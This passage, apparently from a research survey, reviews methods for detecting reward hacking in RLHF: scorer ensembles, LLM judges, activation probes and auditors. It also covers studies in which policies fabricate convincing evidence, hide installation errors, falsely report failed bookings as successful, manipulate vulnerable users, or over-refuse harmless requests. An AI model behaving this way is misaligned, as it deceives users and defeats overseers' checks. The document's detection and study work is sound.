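When the errors of five scorers have a correlation of 0.9, the scorers show a spread of only 0.10, but their mean has an error variance of 0.92. Using 50 scorers barely reduces that variance. Independent scorers show ten times the spread, yet their mean is far more accurate.

The same thing can happen over a training run. Suppose the shared and individual parts of the error both start with a variance of 0.1, and the variance of the shared part then grows to 0.9 as the policy learns to write tables that every scorer overrates. The error variance of the mean rises from 0.12 to 0.92, but the spread between scorers stays at 0.10, so the alarm never triggers.

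Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no analysis of the scores alone can detect an error that every scorer shares. If every scorer gives a response one point too many, the scores are the same as they would be if the response were one point better and every scorer were right. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence of quality, such as an answer key.

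They also analyse how choosing the response with the highest average score favours responses whose remaining error is positive. For five scorers with normally distributed errors, their bound on how much the average score overstates the quality of the response chosen from 100 is about $1.4\sigma$ if the scorers are independent and $2.9\sigma$ if $\rho = 0.9$.

In a test on school maths problems, panels of five scorers selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single scorers. No combining rule did detectably better than the plain mean. The test had limited statistical power because the small model that wrote the answers got only 3% of its attempts right, but Eisenstein and colleagues also found small differences between rules. Both results suggest that a team gains more from making its scorers independent than from finding a better rule for combining their scores.

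### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Training and running several full reward models takes a lot of compute, so many researchers instead attach several small output layers to one pretrained model, or use Bayesian methods to estimate how uncertain a single reward model is. These output layers have even more in common than Coste's reward models did, so given Eisenstein's evidence, they are likely to share more errors.

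*RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares common methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Each reward model gives every response a range of plausible scores, and the researchers count a prediction about which of two responses is better as confident if their ranges don't overlap. An uncertainty alarm would miss confident mistakes. The size of the reward model and the model it started from affected the results most, and the researchers think most earlier work would have benefited from starting with models already tuned to predict rewards.

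*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains one reward model to predict several quantiles of the reward and uses the width of the resulting interval to measure uncertainty. The method guarantees how often the interval contains the reward. Such guarantees normally assume that new responses resemble those used for calibration, and optimisation undermines that assumption.

Calibration is difficult even before the policy changes, partly because training usually discards how strongly raters preferred a response. Hahami and colleagues recommend keeping the raters' stated confidence so the reward model can learn from it.

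### Language models as outside judges

A language-model judge can avoid one source of shared error because it need not be trained on the same comparisons as the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2, a Google language model, to judge which of two responses was better. They presented each pair in both orders, sampled eight verdicts per order and took the majority. PaLM 2's verdicts revealed more reward hacking than the large reward model's scores did, probably because the large reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models under test. A team can plot a judge's win rates next to the reward model's predictions, as it would with human ratings, but the judge costs much less.

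Judges also share errors with one another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people, so an error here means a departure from human judgement. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent judges with the same information is

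$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as its best judge. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which means they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons between systems, one appeared significantly better only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

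Stronger judges aren't necessarily more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models had more similar errors. A model used as a judge also overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own developer. A team should therefore avoid a judge from the same model family as the policy or the reward model.

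Even judges of different types may make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, a cheaper kind of judge.

These correlations are between judges, but a training team needs to know how often a judge misses the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the judge and the reward model are each wrong on 20% of comparisons. If their errors were independent, the judge would catch 80% of the reward model's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.39, it would catch about half. The correlation could be higher for errors involving length and formatting, since language-model judges often share the reward model's bias toward both. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples, which a team can do for its own judge and reward model.

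### Reading the reward and the judge together

In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) tracked scores from a reward model and two outside judges across a set of small training runs. The policies, about the size of the 2019 language model GPT-2, were trained with DPO or with PPO at various KL penalties, including an aggressive setting with no penalty. The judges, a Claude model and an OpenAI model, each rated responses for helpfulness from 1 to 10.

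Abahana compared responses to the same prompt at successive checkpoints, which gave 1,920 transitions over 64 prompts. The learned reward and the main judge's score both changed in 448 of those transitions.

| Learned reward | Judge's score | Abahana's label | Transitions | What an observer can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | 100 | The response may have improved, or both scorers may overrate the same feature |
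| Up | Down | Reward hacking | 127 | At least one scorer is wrong about the change, and a person should read both responses |
| Down | Down | Optimisation collapse | 99 | The response probably got worse, and the learned reward already shows it |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | 122 | The reward model may penalise something useful, or the judge may overrate something useless |

In the other transitions, at least one score stayed the same. Abahana uses a separate label, evaluator gaming, for cases where the two judges' scores moved in opposite directions. Even if all three scores rise together, the scorers may be making the same mistake as the human raters.

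One clear case of reward hacking involved a question about tax software. An earlier checkpoint mentioned two real products, H&R Block and TurboTax, but a later one recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The learned reward rose, while the judges' ratings fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4.

Many of the other labels may reflect noise. Abahana took one rating per judge for each response and counted almost any change in score as a movement. If both scores had moved up or down at random, each of the four patterns would have appeared about 112 times, and the actual counts are not significantly different from that ($p \approx 0.13$). The aggressive PPO run had the highest rate of reward hacking, at 37 of 256 transitions, but random movement would have produced about 30. Rating each response several times and ignoring small changes would make the labels more reliable.

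Abahana also found that averages can hide failures on individual prompts. In 3 of 12 training settings, no checkpoint average showed reward hacking, although some prompts did. The results for each prompt are therefore worth keeping, even if noise accounts for some of these cases.

Abahana also measured the reward model's uncertainty by running it four times per response with random parts switched off and checking how much its scores varied. With a penalty on this uncertainty, the rate of reward hacking in the aggressive setting fell from 14.5% to about 11%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

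A statistical model that used only measurements from before each transition predicted reward hacking with an AUROC of 0.82, but about five in six of its alarms were false. Its training and test data came from the same prompts and runs, so it may do worse on new ones. A high previous rating from the main judge was the strongest predictor, and a low previous learned reward also raised the predicted risk. Noise alone would produce this pattern, because an unusually high rating tends to fall next time and an unusually low reward tends to rise. The reward model's uncertainty contributed little, and higher uncertainty slightly lowered the predicted risk. Abahana recommends using such warnings to choose which prompts and checkpoints people should review, not to certify a model as safe.

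## Signals inside the reward model and the trained model

Ensembles and outside judges work from scores or verdicts, which leave out most of what a model computes. As a reward model processes a response, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, or hidden states, and its final layer turns the last list into one score. Two responses can therefore get the same score for different reasons. Suppose the last list had only two numbers, one for content and one for presentation, and the score were their sum. A plain correct answer with activations (1.8, 0.2) and a wrong answer with a table and activations (0.2, 1.8) would both score 2.0, even though their activations are easy to tell apart.

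Real activations contain thousands of numbers, with no labels to show which ones reflect content. The simplest tool for reading them is a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights on responses that someone has sorted into sound and faulty. In the example, weights of +1 and −1 would give 1.6 for the correct answer and −1.6 for the wrong one. Newer detectors are more complex, but most still need someone to identify some faults first.

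### InfoRM and the Cluster Separation Index

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built a reward model with an information bottleneck, which limits how much the model can retain about each response. An encoder turns the response into a short list of numbers, each with a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$, and adds random noise according to the spread. A small second network computes the score from the noisy list. Training minimises

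$$-\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big) + \lambda\,\big(K_{\text{chosen}} + K_{\text{rejected}}\big),$$

where $K$ adds up a cost of $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + s^2 - 1 - \log s^2)$ for each number in the list. A number that carries no information about the response has $\mu = 0$ and $s = 1$, and costs nothing. One with $\mu = 2$ and $s = 0.1$ carries precise information and costs 3.8. Training therefore tends to discard information unless it helps predict which response raters chose.

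The bottleneck can remove some shortcuts. Across a range of prompt datasets, policies trained on InfoRM wrote much shorter responses than policies trained on an ordinary reward model. But if hurried raters reliably prefer tables, the presence of a table helps predict their choices, so the bottleneck would probably keep that information.

The bottleneck also maps the reference model's responses to a compact region. When Miao and colleagues plotted a trained policy's responses in the same space, most of the ones GPT-4 judged overoptimised lay far outside that region. In an ordinary reward model's activations, outliers did not reliably indicate a fault. A team that wants this signal therefore has to train an InfoRM model, though it can optimise the policy against a different reward model and use InfoRM just for monitoring.

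The Cluster Separation Index turns the outliers into a single number:

1. Collect responses to a fixed set of prompts from the reference model and the current policy, and encode them all with InfoRM.
2. Group the policy's responses with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins nearby points into clusters without needing to know the number of clusters in advance.
3. Find the centre $c_i$ of each cluster and its distance to the nearest reference response.
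4. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster, and add up the results.

With $|C_i|$ as the size of cluster $i$ and $S$ as the set of encoded reference responses,

$$\text{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i| \cdot \min_{s \in S} \lVert c_i - s \rVert.$$

For example, 100 policy responses might start as one cluster whose centre is 0.2 from the nearest reference response, which gives an index of 100 × 0.2 = 20. If ten of them later form a new cluster whose centre is 6 from the nearest reference response, the index rises to 90 × 0.2 + 10 × 6 = 78. Because the index is a total, doubling the number of prompts would roughly double it, so a team has to use the same prompts to compare checkpoints.

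Because the index uses the nearest reference response, a single response can keep it low even when there is a problem. If the reference model had given one response 0.5 units from the new cluster, the index would be 23 instead of 78. The index is therefore better at detecting new kinds of response than changes in how often an existing kind occurs. For example, if the reference model occasionally gave the wrong savings answer with a table, the index might hardly change even if the policy came to give that answer every time.

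Miao and colleagues tracked the index while training a 7-billion-parameter policy. With an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high, while with InfoRM it stayed low. The same pattern appeared on sixteen prompt datasets, which shows that the signal doesn't depend on one set of prompts. But they seem to have tested the same trained policies on all sixteen, so this is weaker evidence than sixteen separate training runs would be.

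The jump also coincided with the appearance of outliers, but this is expected because the index is designed to measure them. A comparison of several InfoRM settings is more useful. The setting with the lowest index also produced the policy with the highest win rate, as judged by GPT-4. The researchers acknowledge that the method has some delay, and it requires new responses from the policy at every check.

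### Outlier probability and energy loss

The same group later revised the distance measure in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025). The new measure, Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how widely the reference responses spread in each direction. A response one unit from their average is ordinary in a direction where their standard deviation is 1, but extreme where it is 0.1. The monitor reports the proportion of the policy's responses that are improbably far from the reference responses. This proportion doesn't grow with the number of prompts, and one unusual reference response can no longer hide a whole cluster of policy responses. The monitor still misses a faulty response within the normal spread, however often the policy repeats it.

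*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), also from this group, uses the policy's activations, so it needs no special reward model. Energy loss is the sum of the absolute values entering the policy's final layer minus the sum of those leaving it. If (3, −2, 1) enters and (2, −1, 1) leaves, the loss is 6 − 4 = 2. The researchers found that energy loss rises gradually during reinforcement learning and excessively when reward hacking sets in. It takes little computation, but some increase is normal, so a team would need healthy runs for comparison to judge whether a rise is excessive.

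### Adversarial Reward Auditing

A detector that learns from examples of exploits can't be trained until a policy has found some. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) produce these examples deliberately by training a policy, the hacker, to exploit a fixed reward model. A small neural network, the auditor, uses the reward model's activations to estimate the probability that a response is genuinely good. The hacker's training reward combines the reward model's score with a penalty for responses the auditor rates as unlikely to be good, which pushes the hacker towards exploits the auditor misses. After an initial period, they train the auditor further only when the hacker has begun to fool it.

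The genuine examples are raters' preferred responses, which the researchers check against a measure specific to the task. Choosing the exploits is harder because some of the hacker's high-scoring responses may be good. For each prompt, the researchers compare the hacker's response with the chosen and rejected ones and compute

$$S = (1 - C)\,G, \qquad G = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{r_{\text{hacker}} - r_{\text{chosen}}}{|r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}|}\right).$$

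$G$ measures by how much the hacker's response outscores the chosen one. $C$ is the cosine of the angle between two directions in the reward model's activations, one from the rejected response to the chosen one and the other from the rejected response to the hacker's. $C$ is 1 when the directions are the same.

Suppose the rejected response scores 0, the chosen one 1 and the hacker's 2, so $G = 1$. If $C = 0.2$, the hacker's response earned its extra reward by changing something other than what raters preferred. $S$ is then 0.8, and the response is a likely exploit. If $C = 0.95$, $S$ is only 0.05.

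This formula could miss the savings failure. The hurried raters chose answer A, with its table and wrong sum, over the correct answer B, so the direction from B to A counts as an improvement. A response with the same wrong sum and a larger table might go further in that direction, with a high $C$ and a low $S$. An answer key could keep A out of the genuine examples, but $S$ would still be too low to mark the new response as an exploit. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that faults in the preference data and faults that follow the raters' preferred direction may need other methods.

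They tested the auditor on three faults: sycophancy, excessive length and code gaming, in which a program passes the visible tests without solving the problem. Its average AUROC was 0.82, meaning it ranked a random exploit as more suspicious than a random genuine response 82% of the time. Training the auditor on exploits selected by $G$ alone gave 0.78, and confirming the exploits with task-specific measures gave 0.80. Most of the performance therefore doesn't depend on the direction of the raters' preferences.

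In another test, the researchers collected 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits that all had a high learned reward.

| Scorer | Average score, genuine responses | Average score, exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading only the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor, reading the activations | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The reward model's scores are close because the researchers selected responses with similar scores. The auditor separated the groups best, so the activations contain useful information that is missing from the score. But GPT-4 also separated them well without seeing any activations, so many of these exploits were visible in the text.

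Beigi and colleagues also report low error rates. For sycophancy, the auditor wrongly flagged 6.8% of genuine responses and missed 8.6% of exploits. Those rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.85, and the rates for length and code gaming imply about 0.89 or more. The error rates must therefore come from an easier test than the one that gave the 0.82 average.

Even with these error rates, most of the responses the auditor flags would be sound when faults are rare. If 1% of 10,000 responses were faulty, it would catch about 91 of the 100 faults and wrongly flag about 670 sound responses. The auditor could still be useful for tracking a run. If the share of faulty responses rose from 1% to 5%, the share flagged would rise from about 7.6% to 11.0%, and a sample of 1,000 responses per checkpoint would probably reveal the change. The team would then need to read the flagged responses to find the cause.

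The auditor worked less well on faults it wasn't trained on. When it was trained on sycophancy and tested on excessive length, or the reverse, its AUROC was 0.75 to 0.77. When it was trained on code gaming and tested on another fault, or the reverse, its AUROC was 0.55 to 0.62, not far above chance. The faults spread more easily than the ability to detect them. The sycophancy rate of a hacker trained only on code gaming rose from 36.2% to 58.7%.

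The researchers also multiplied the learned reward by a power of the auditor's probability during training, so that suspicious responses received a lower reward. On Llama-3.1-8B, the sycophancy rate with this method was 36.4%, compared with 67.6% after ordinary PPO training and 34.1% before reinforcement learning.

A team using this method needs access to the reward model's activations and has to train two additional networks. The method also assumes that the reward model stays fixed, so in iterated RLHF the team would probably have to retrain the auditor every round.

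### IR³

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) infer the objective a policy learned by comparing its responses with those of the model it started from. This method needs no access to the reward model.

The method trains a new scoring network on sets of five responses to the same prompt, one from the trained policy and four from the reference model. The network gives each response a score $R$, and the probability that response $i$ came from the trained policy is

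$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{\sum_j e^{R_j}}.$$

If the policy's response scores 2.0 and the four others score 0.5 each, this probability is about 0.53, compared with 0.20 for a random guess. Training raises the scores of whatever became more common during reinforcement learning. The resulting score estimates the same quantity as DPO's implicit reward, up to a scale and a constant for each prompt, but it comes from a separate network that researchers can analyze.

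To test the reconstruction, the researchers trained policies against five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and original rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, though the paper's abstract gives only the highest figure. They also trained new policies on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4 preferred these policies' responses to the originals' 48% of the time on average, close to the 50% expected from equally good policies.

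The next step uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of patterns from a large learned dictionary. Allowing only a few active patterns per response encourages each to represent something recognisable, such as a refusal phrase or a list. The scoring network's last layer is linear, so each active pattern, or feature, adds a fixed multiple of its strength to the score. For answer A in the savings example, a score of 2.0 might consist of 1.2 for the table, 0.6 for confident wording, −0.1 for the arithmetic and a constant of 0.3.

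Finally, the researchers identify the features responsible for a known fault. They collect examples of that fault and calculate

$$H_i = \frac{\text{feature } i\text{'s average contribution on faulty examples} - \text{its usual average}}{\text{its usual standard deviation}}.$$

They flag features that raise the score on the faulty examples and have $H_i$ above 2. If the table feature usually adds 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.4, but adds 1.2 on the faulty examples, $H_i$ is 2.25 and the method flags it. If confident wording usually adds 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and adds 0.6 on the faulty examples, $H_i$ is about 0.7 and the method does not flag it. The detector scores any new response by the combined contribution of the flagged features.

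The table shows the detector's AUROC on three kinds of fault, beside the learned reward and a simple rule written for each fault.

| Fault | Learned reward | Simple rule | IR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overoptimisation in a simulated setting | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Excessive length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The paper also claims more than 90% precision (the share of flagged responses that are faulty), but it has no table to support this. The area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all thresholds, ranges from 0.78 to 0.84. The detector could exceed 90% precision at a strict threshold, but it might then miss many faults.

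The method flagged 22 features for excessive length, which fell into four groups based on GPT-4o's descriptions: wordiness, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding. It flagged 19 for excessive caution, including refusal phrases and hedging. These descriptions are easier to act on than a single alarm. When the researchers retrained the policy with a penalty on the flagged features, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, with no loss in appropriate refusals.

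Collecting the comparisons takes about 50,000 prompts, and the analysis happens after training, when the team has already paid for the run. The analysis also requires roughly 100 to 500 examples of the fault, which Beigi and colleagues acknowledge limits its use for faults nobody anticipated.

A team could use part of the method without labelled examples by listing the features that contribute most to the reconstructed reward and reading responses that activate them. This could reveal, for example, that the policy now favours tables, but someone would still have to check whether the sums in those tables are correct.

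### Similar hidden states in faulty outputs

The policy's hidden states may also distinguish faulty responses from normal ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned to exploit this and apologised persistently until training collapsed.

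To see whether such behaviour shows up in hidden states, the researchers took 100 prompts and sorted the policy's responses by hand, with eight faulty and eight normal ones per prompt. They averaged the last layer's hidden states over each response and calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of responses. The average similarity was 0.67 between faulty responses, 0.75 between normal responses, and 0.45 between a faulty and a normal response.

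This suggests a simple detector that checks whether a new response is closer to known faulty examples or to known normal ones, but a difference in averages doesn't show how often the detector would be right. Hidden states also reflect the words in a response. If most of the faulty responses contained an apology, their hidden states would be similar for that reason alone, and searching for the word "sorry" might work as well.

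Huang and colleagues use the hidden states to improve the reward model rather than to flag failures. They feed the states into the reward model's final layers and update those layers throughout training. Accuracy on held-out preference comparisons rose from 72.3% for the original reward model to between 77.4% and 78.6%. The updates use no new human labels and instead treat the highest-scoring response in each group as better than the lowest-scoring one. If the reward model strongly favoured apologies, the updates could therefore reinforce that mistake.

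### Who labelled the faults

Most of these results depend on someone having recognised the faulty responses, and the labels came from different places.

| Detector | Source of the labels | Faults tested |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster Separation Index | GPT-4, following written guidelines | Excessive caution, ignoring the request, repetitive or meaningless text |
| Auditor | Task-specific measures and scores computed from the reward model | Sycophancy, excessive length, code gaming |
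| IR³ | Not stated for the test set | Simulated overoptimisation, excessive length, excessive caution |
| Hidden-state similarity | The researchers, by hand | Faults they could recognise by reading |

Miao and colleagues wrote their guidelines by summarising common behaviours from earlier research, so GPT-4 was checking for known faults. Repetitive text is easy to find by reading a few samples. Sycophancy comes closer to a silent failure because a sycophantic answer can be fluent and pleasing. The researchers could measure it because they knew the right answers and could check whether the policy still gave them when a user disagreed. In Beigi and colleagues' training runs, sycophancy was also the fault for which the learned reward and true performance took longest to diverge.

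Labels based on visible faults can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose that of 1,000 responses, 40 are padded with repetition and 60 are well written but contain a wrong sum. A labeller with guidelines about repetition marks only the 40. A detector that catches 36 of those and nothing else appears to find 90% of the faults, but it has found only 36% of them. A detector that caught all 100 would appear to have a precision of only 40%, because the 60 wrong sums would count as false alarms. A team using this test to choose between the two could easily pick the worse one.

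More accurate labels would not always solve the problem. If the reward model never learned to check compound interest, its activations may contain nothing that distinguishes a correct sum from a wrong one in the same layout. No detector that reads only those activations could then tell the two apart.

The policy's activations might contain more information about failures than the reward model's, because a policy can sometimes do a calculation that its reward model cannot. But in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), a probe trained on planted faults did no better than chance on misleading answers that arose unintentionally.

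### Using a detector on a new model

A threshold chosen for one model may not suit another. Huang and colleagues ran the same response through one policy at four points in training and found substantially different hidden states, so a threshold based on those states could become unsuitable during a single run. The Cluster Separation Index has no natural scale, because its distances depend on how the particular InfoRM model encodes responses. Outliers were still associated with faults when Miao and colleagues changed the size and weight of the bottleneck, which suggests that this pattern is more robust than any specific threshold.

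The main experiments used policies of 8 billion parameters or fewer. The larger models that companies release may produce subtler faults, and Miao and colleagues list much larger models as an open question.

Independent evidence supports InfoRM more as a reward model than as a detector. Beigi and colleagues used it as a rival training method. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the sycophancy rate from 67.6% to 43.7% but also lowered the helpfulness score from 79.2 to 65.2. They did not test its detector, the Cluster Separation Index. The published results for the auditor and IR³ come from a single research group, and neither paper compares its detector with the index.

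Before relying on any of these detectors, a team can test it on questions with checkable answers. The team can prepare 200 correct and 200 wrong responses, matched in layout, length and tone, and measure how well the detector separates them. With samples of this size, a detector that scored responses at random would usually have an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.56. A detector in that range has shown no useful ability to find this kind of error, even if it reliably catches padding and needless refusals.

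## When human raters approve of the fault

Fresh comparisons and detectors trained on labelled faults can't reveal mistakes that the raters and labellers don't notice. To find rater errors, a team needs something the raters lacked, such as an answer key, more time or knowledge of the eventual outcome.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured rater error before and after reinforcement learning, using two tasks where they could check correctness without relying on their raters. (This is a different group from the Wen and colleagues who compared reward model benchmarks.)

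The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Several people had determined the right answers without a time limit. The policy had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its problem's tests.

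For QuALITY, the researchers trained policies against two reward models, a task-specific one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they wrote a rule that imitated their raters. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the rule rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests. Its results had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63).

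The raters were reasonably well qualified. For QuALITY, 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For programming, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers had hired 45 people for QuALITY and 20 for programming, then dropped those who did badly or cheated in a trial round. Raters earned a bonus for correct judgements and didn't know which model had produced an answer.

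| | QuALITY, task-specific reward model | QuALITY, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False approval rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. Approval could still rise because of an increase in the false approval rate, which is the share of wrong answers that raters accept as right. If half of all answers are correct, and raters accept 70% of the correct ones and 41% of the wrong ones, overall approval is 55.5%. If they start accepting 65% of the wrong ones, approval rises to 67.5% although no answer has improved.

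Wen and colleagues computed this rate only on questions that both the earlier and the trained model got wrong. Otherwise, a model that had learned to answer the easy questions would have only hard ones left among its mistakes, which alone could raise the rate. About 100 of the sampled questions in each setting met this condition. If each answer received one independent rating, the standard error of the change would be about 7 points, so increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

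The raters did not put in less effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors when judging the trained model.

The raters' comments suggest that after training, the model still invented evidence, but the evidence was more relevant and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters relied on their own tests instead of reading the code. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, and its clearer layout made the error easy to find.

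As a control, the researchers trained policies with true correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, and the false approval rate increased much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the wrong answers more convincing.

### The dispute over the evidence

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on this study but found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). During training on QuALITY, the code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. They asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to determine the answer, and it answered no for 86–88% of questions. GPT-4o was a reasonable judge because it could answer at least 92% of the questions correctly from the full text.

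A policy that answered the remaining 12–14% of questions correctly and guessed on the rest would be right about 56–57% of the time. The starting policy was already right about 52% of the time, so training had little room to improve correctness unless the wording of the questions gave the answers away. The trained policies in the critics' reproduction gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

The reward models' input also left out the story. It contained only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, so the models could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the story. An appendix to the original paper lists these inputs, but the paper presents the setup as standard RLHF and does not discuss what effect leaving out the story might have.

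Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the policy and the general reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the learned reward rose with it, the opposite of the original result.

According to the critics, Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was intentional, because people who evaluate models also work with shortened texts and limited information. This is a fair defence of a weak reward model, since many real raters can't check a long source. It is a less convincing defence of the shortened stories, because a developer who wanted correct answers would try not to train a policy on questions it couldn't answer. The raters in the study had the full passage, so the reward models had less information than the people they stood in for.

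The critique also has limits, most of which it acknowledges. It re-ran one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. When it reintroduced the missing-story problems while keeping its other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the learned reward rose. The missing text therefore seems to explain why the policy failed to improve, but the critique's claim that the missing text entirely explains the reward hacking goes further than this test supports. A policy can also become more convincing while its accuracy stays flat, which only a human study would reveal.

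In the programming experiment, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. The critics did not re-run this experiment, so the size of that effect is unknown.

The human measurements are still valid for these particular policies. People who could consult the passage accepted many more wrong answers after the policies were trained, and their approval rose with little or no gain in correctness. But the study is weak evidence about how often this happens when the policy and reward model have the information they need. The programming result is somewhat stronger evidence than the QuALITY results because most of the programming problems were complete. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

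### Raters who see part of what happened

Evaluators often see only part of what they judge, and a reward model without the story is an extreme case. A user who asks an assistant to install software or search the web, for example, usually sees a short report, not every step. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF favours under these conditions in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

Let $s$ be everything that happened, $G(s)$ its true value and $o(s)$ the part the rater sees. The rater forms a belief $B$ about what probably happened and judges by the expected value under that belief:

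$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid o(s))}\big[G(s')\big].$$

Lang and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF favours the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, which may not have the highest average $G$.

One of their examples is an assistant that can hide error messages while installing software. In the invented figures below, a rater who sees a short log without errors believes there is a 70% chance that the installation worked.

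| What happened | What the rater sees | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| It worked, with a short log | No error | 5 | 3.2 |
| It worked, with a long log that proves it | Proof of success | 4 | 4 |
| It failed, with an error message | An error | 0 | 0 |
| It failed, and the assistant hid the error | No error | −1 | 3.2 |

Hiding the error makes a failed installation worse, because the user has to discover the problem without help, but it raises the apparent value from 0 to 3.2. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The long log is a different fault, overjustification, in which the policy loses a point of true value in order to look better. Lang and colleagues prove that if what the rater sees depends only on what happened, RLHF's preferred policy must show at least one of these faults whenever it is worse than the best available policy.

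Ratings depend as much on what the rater believes as on what the log shows. Suppose an audit found that 90% of this assistant's short, clean logs concealed a failure. A rater who knew this would value such a log at −0.4 and prefer the error message. But even a developer who knows exactly what raters believe can't always correct their ratings. Lang and colleagues show that in some cases, several sets of true values fit the same feedback equally well.

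### Users who reward the fault

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) examines several weaknesses, including hidden information. Micah Carroll, one of the critics of the QuALITY experiment, co-led the study. The researchers repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

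In one task, a booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors, and the policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In simulated therapy conversations, it encouraged drug use and violence when users rewarded it for doing so.

Even when only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy conversations rewarded harmful encouragement, the policy learned to recognise them from their background and gave them that encouragement while treating everyone else normally. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain about two of these users, and a test set that described only self-reliant people would contain none. Average ratings would not reveal the problem either, because the affected users were satisfied.

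The manipulative policies often scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as they had before training. Adding safety data during training improved the test scores more than the behaviour. Using a language-model judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Williams and colleagues designed these situations so that harmful responses could earn high ratings, and they used language models to play the users. The results show what optimising for such ratings can do, but not how many real users would rate harmful responses highly.

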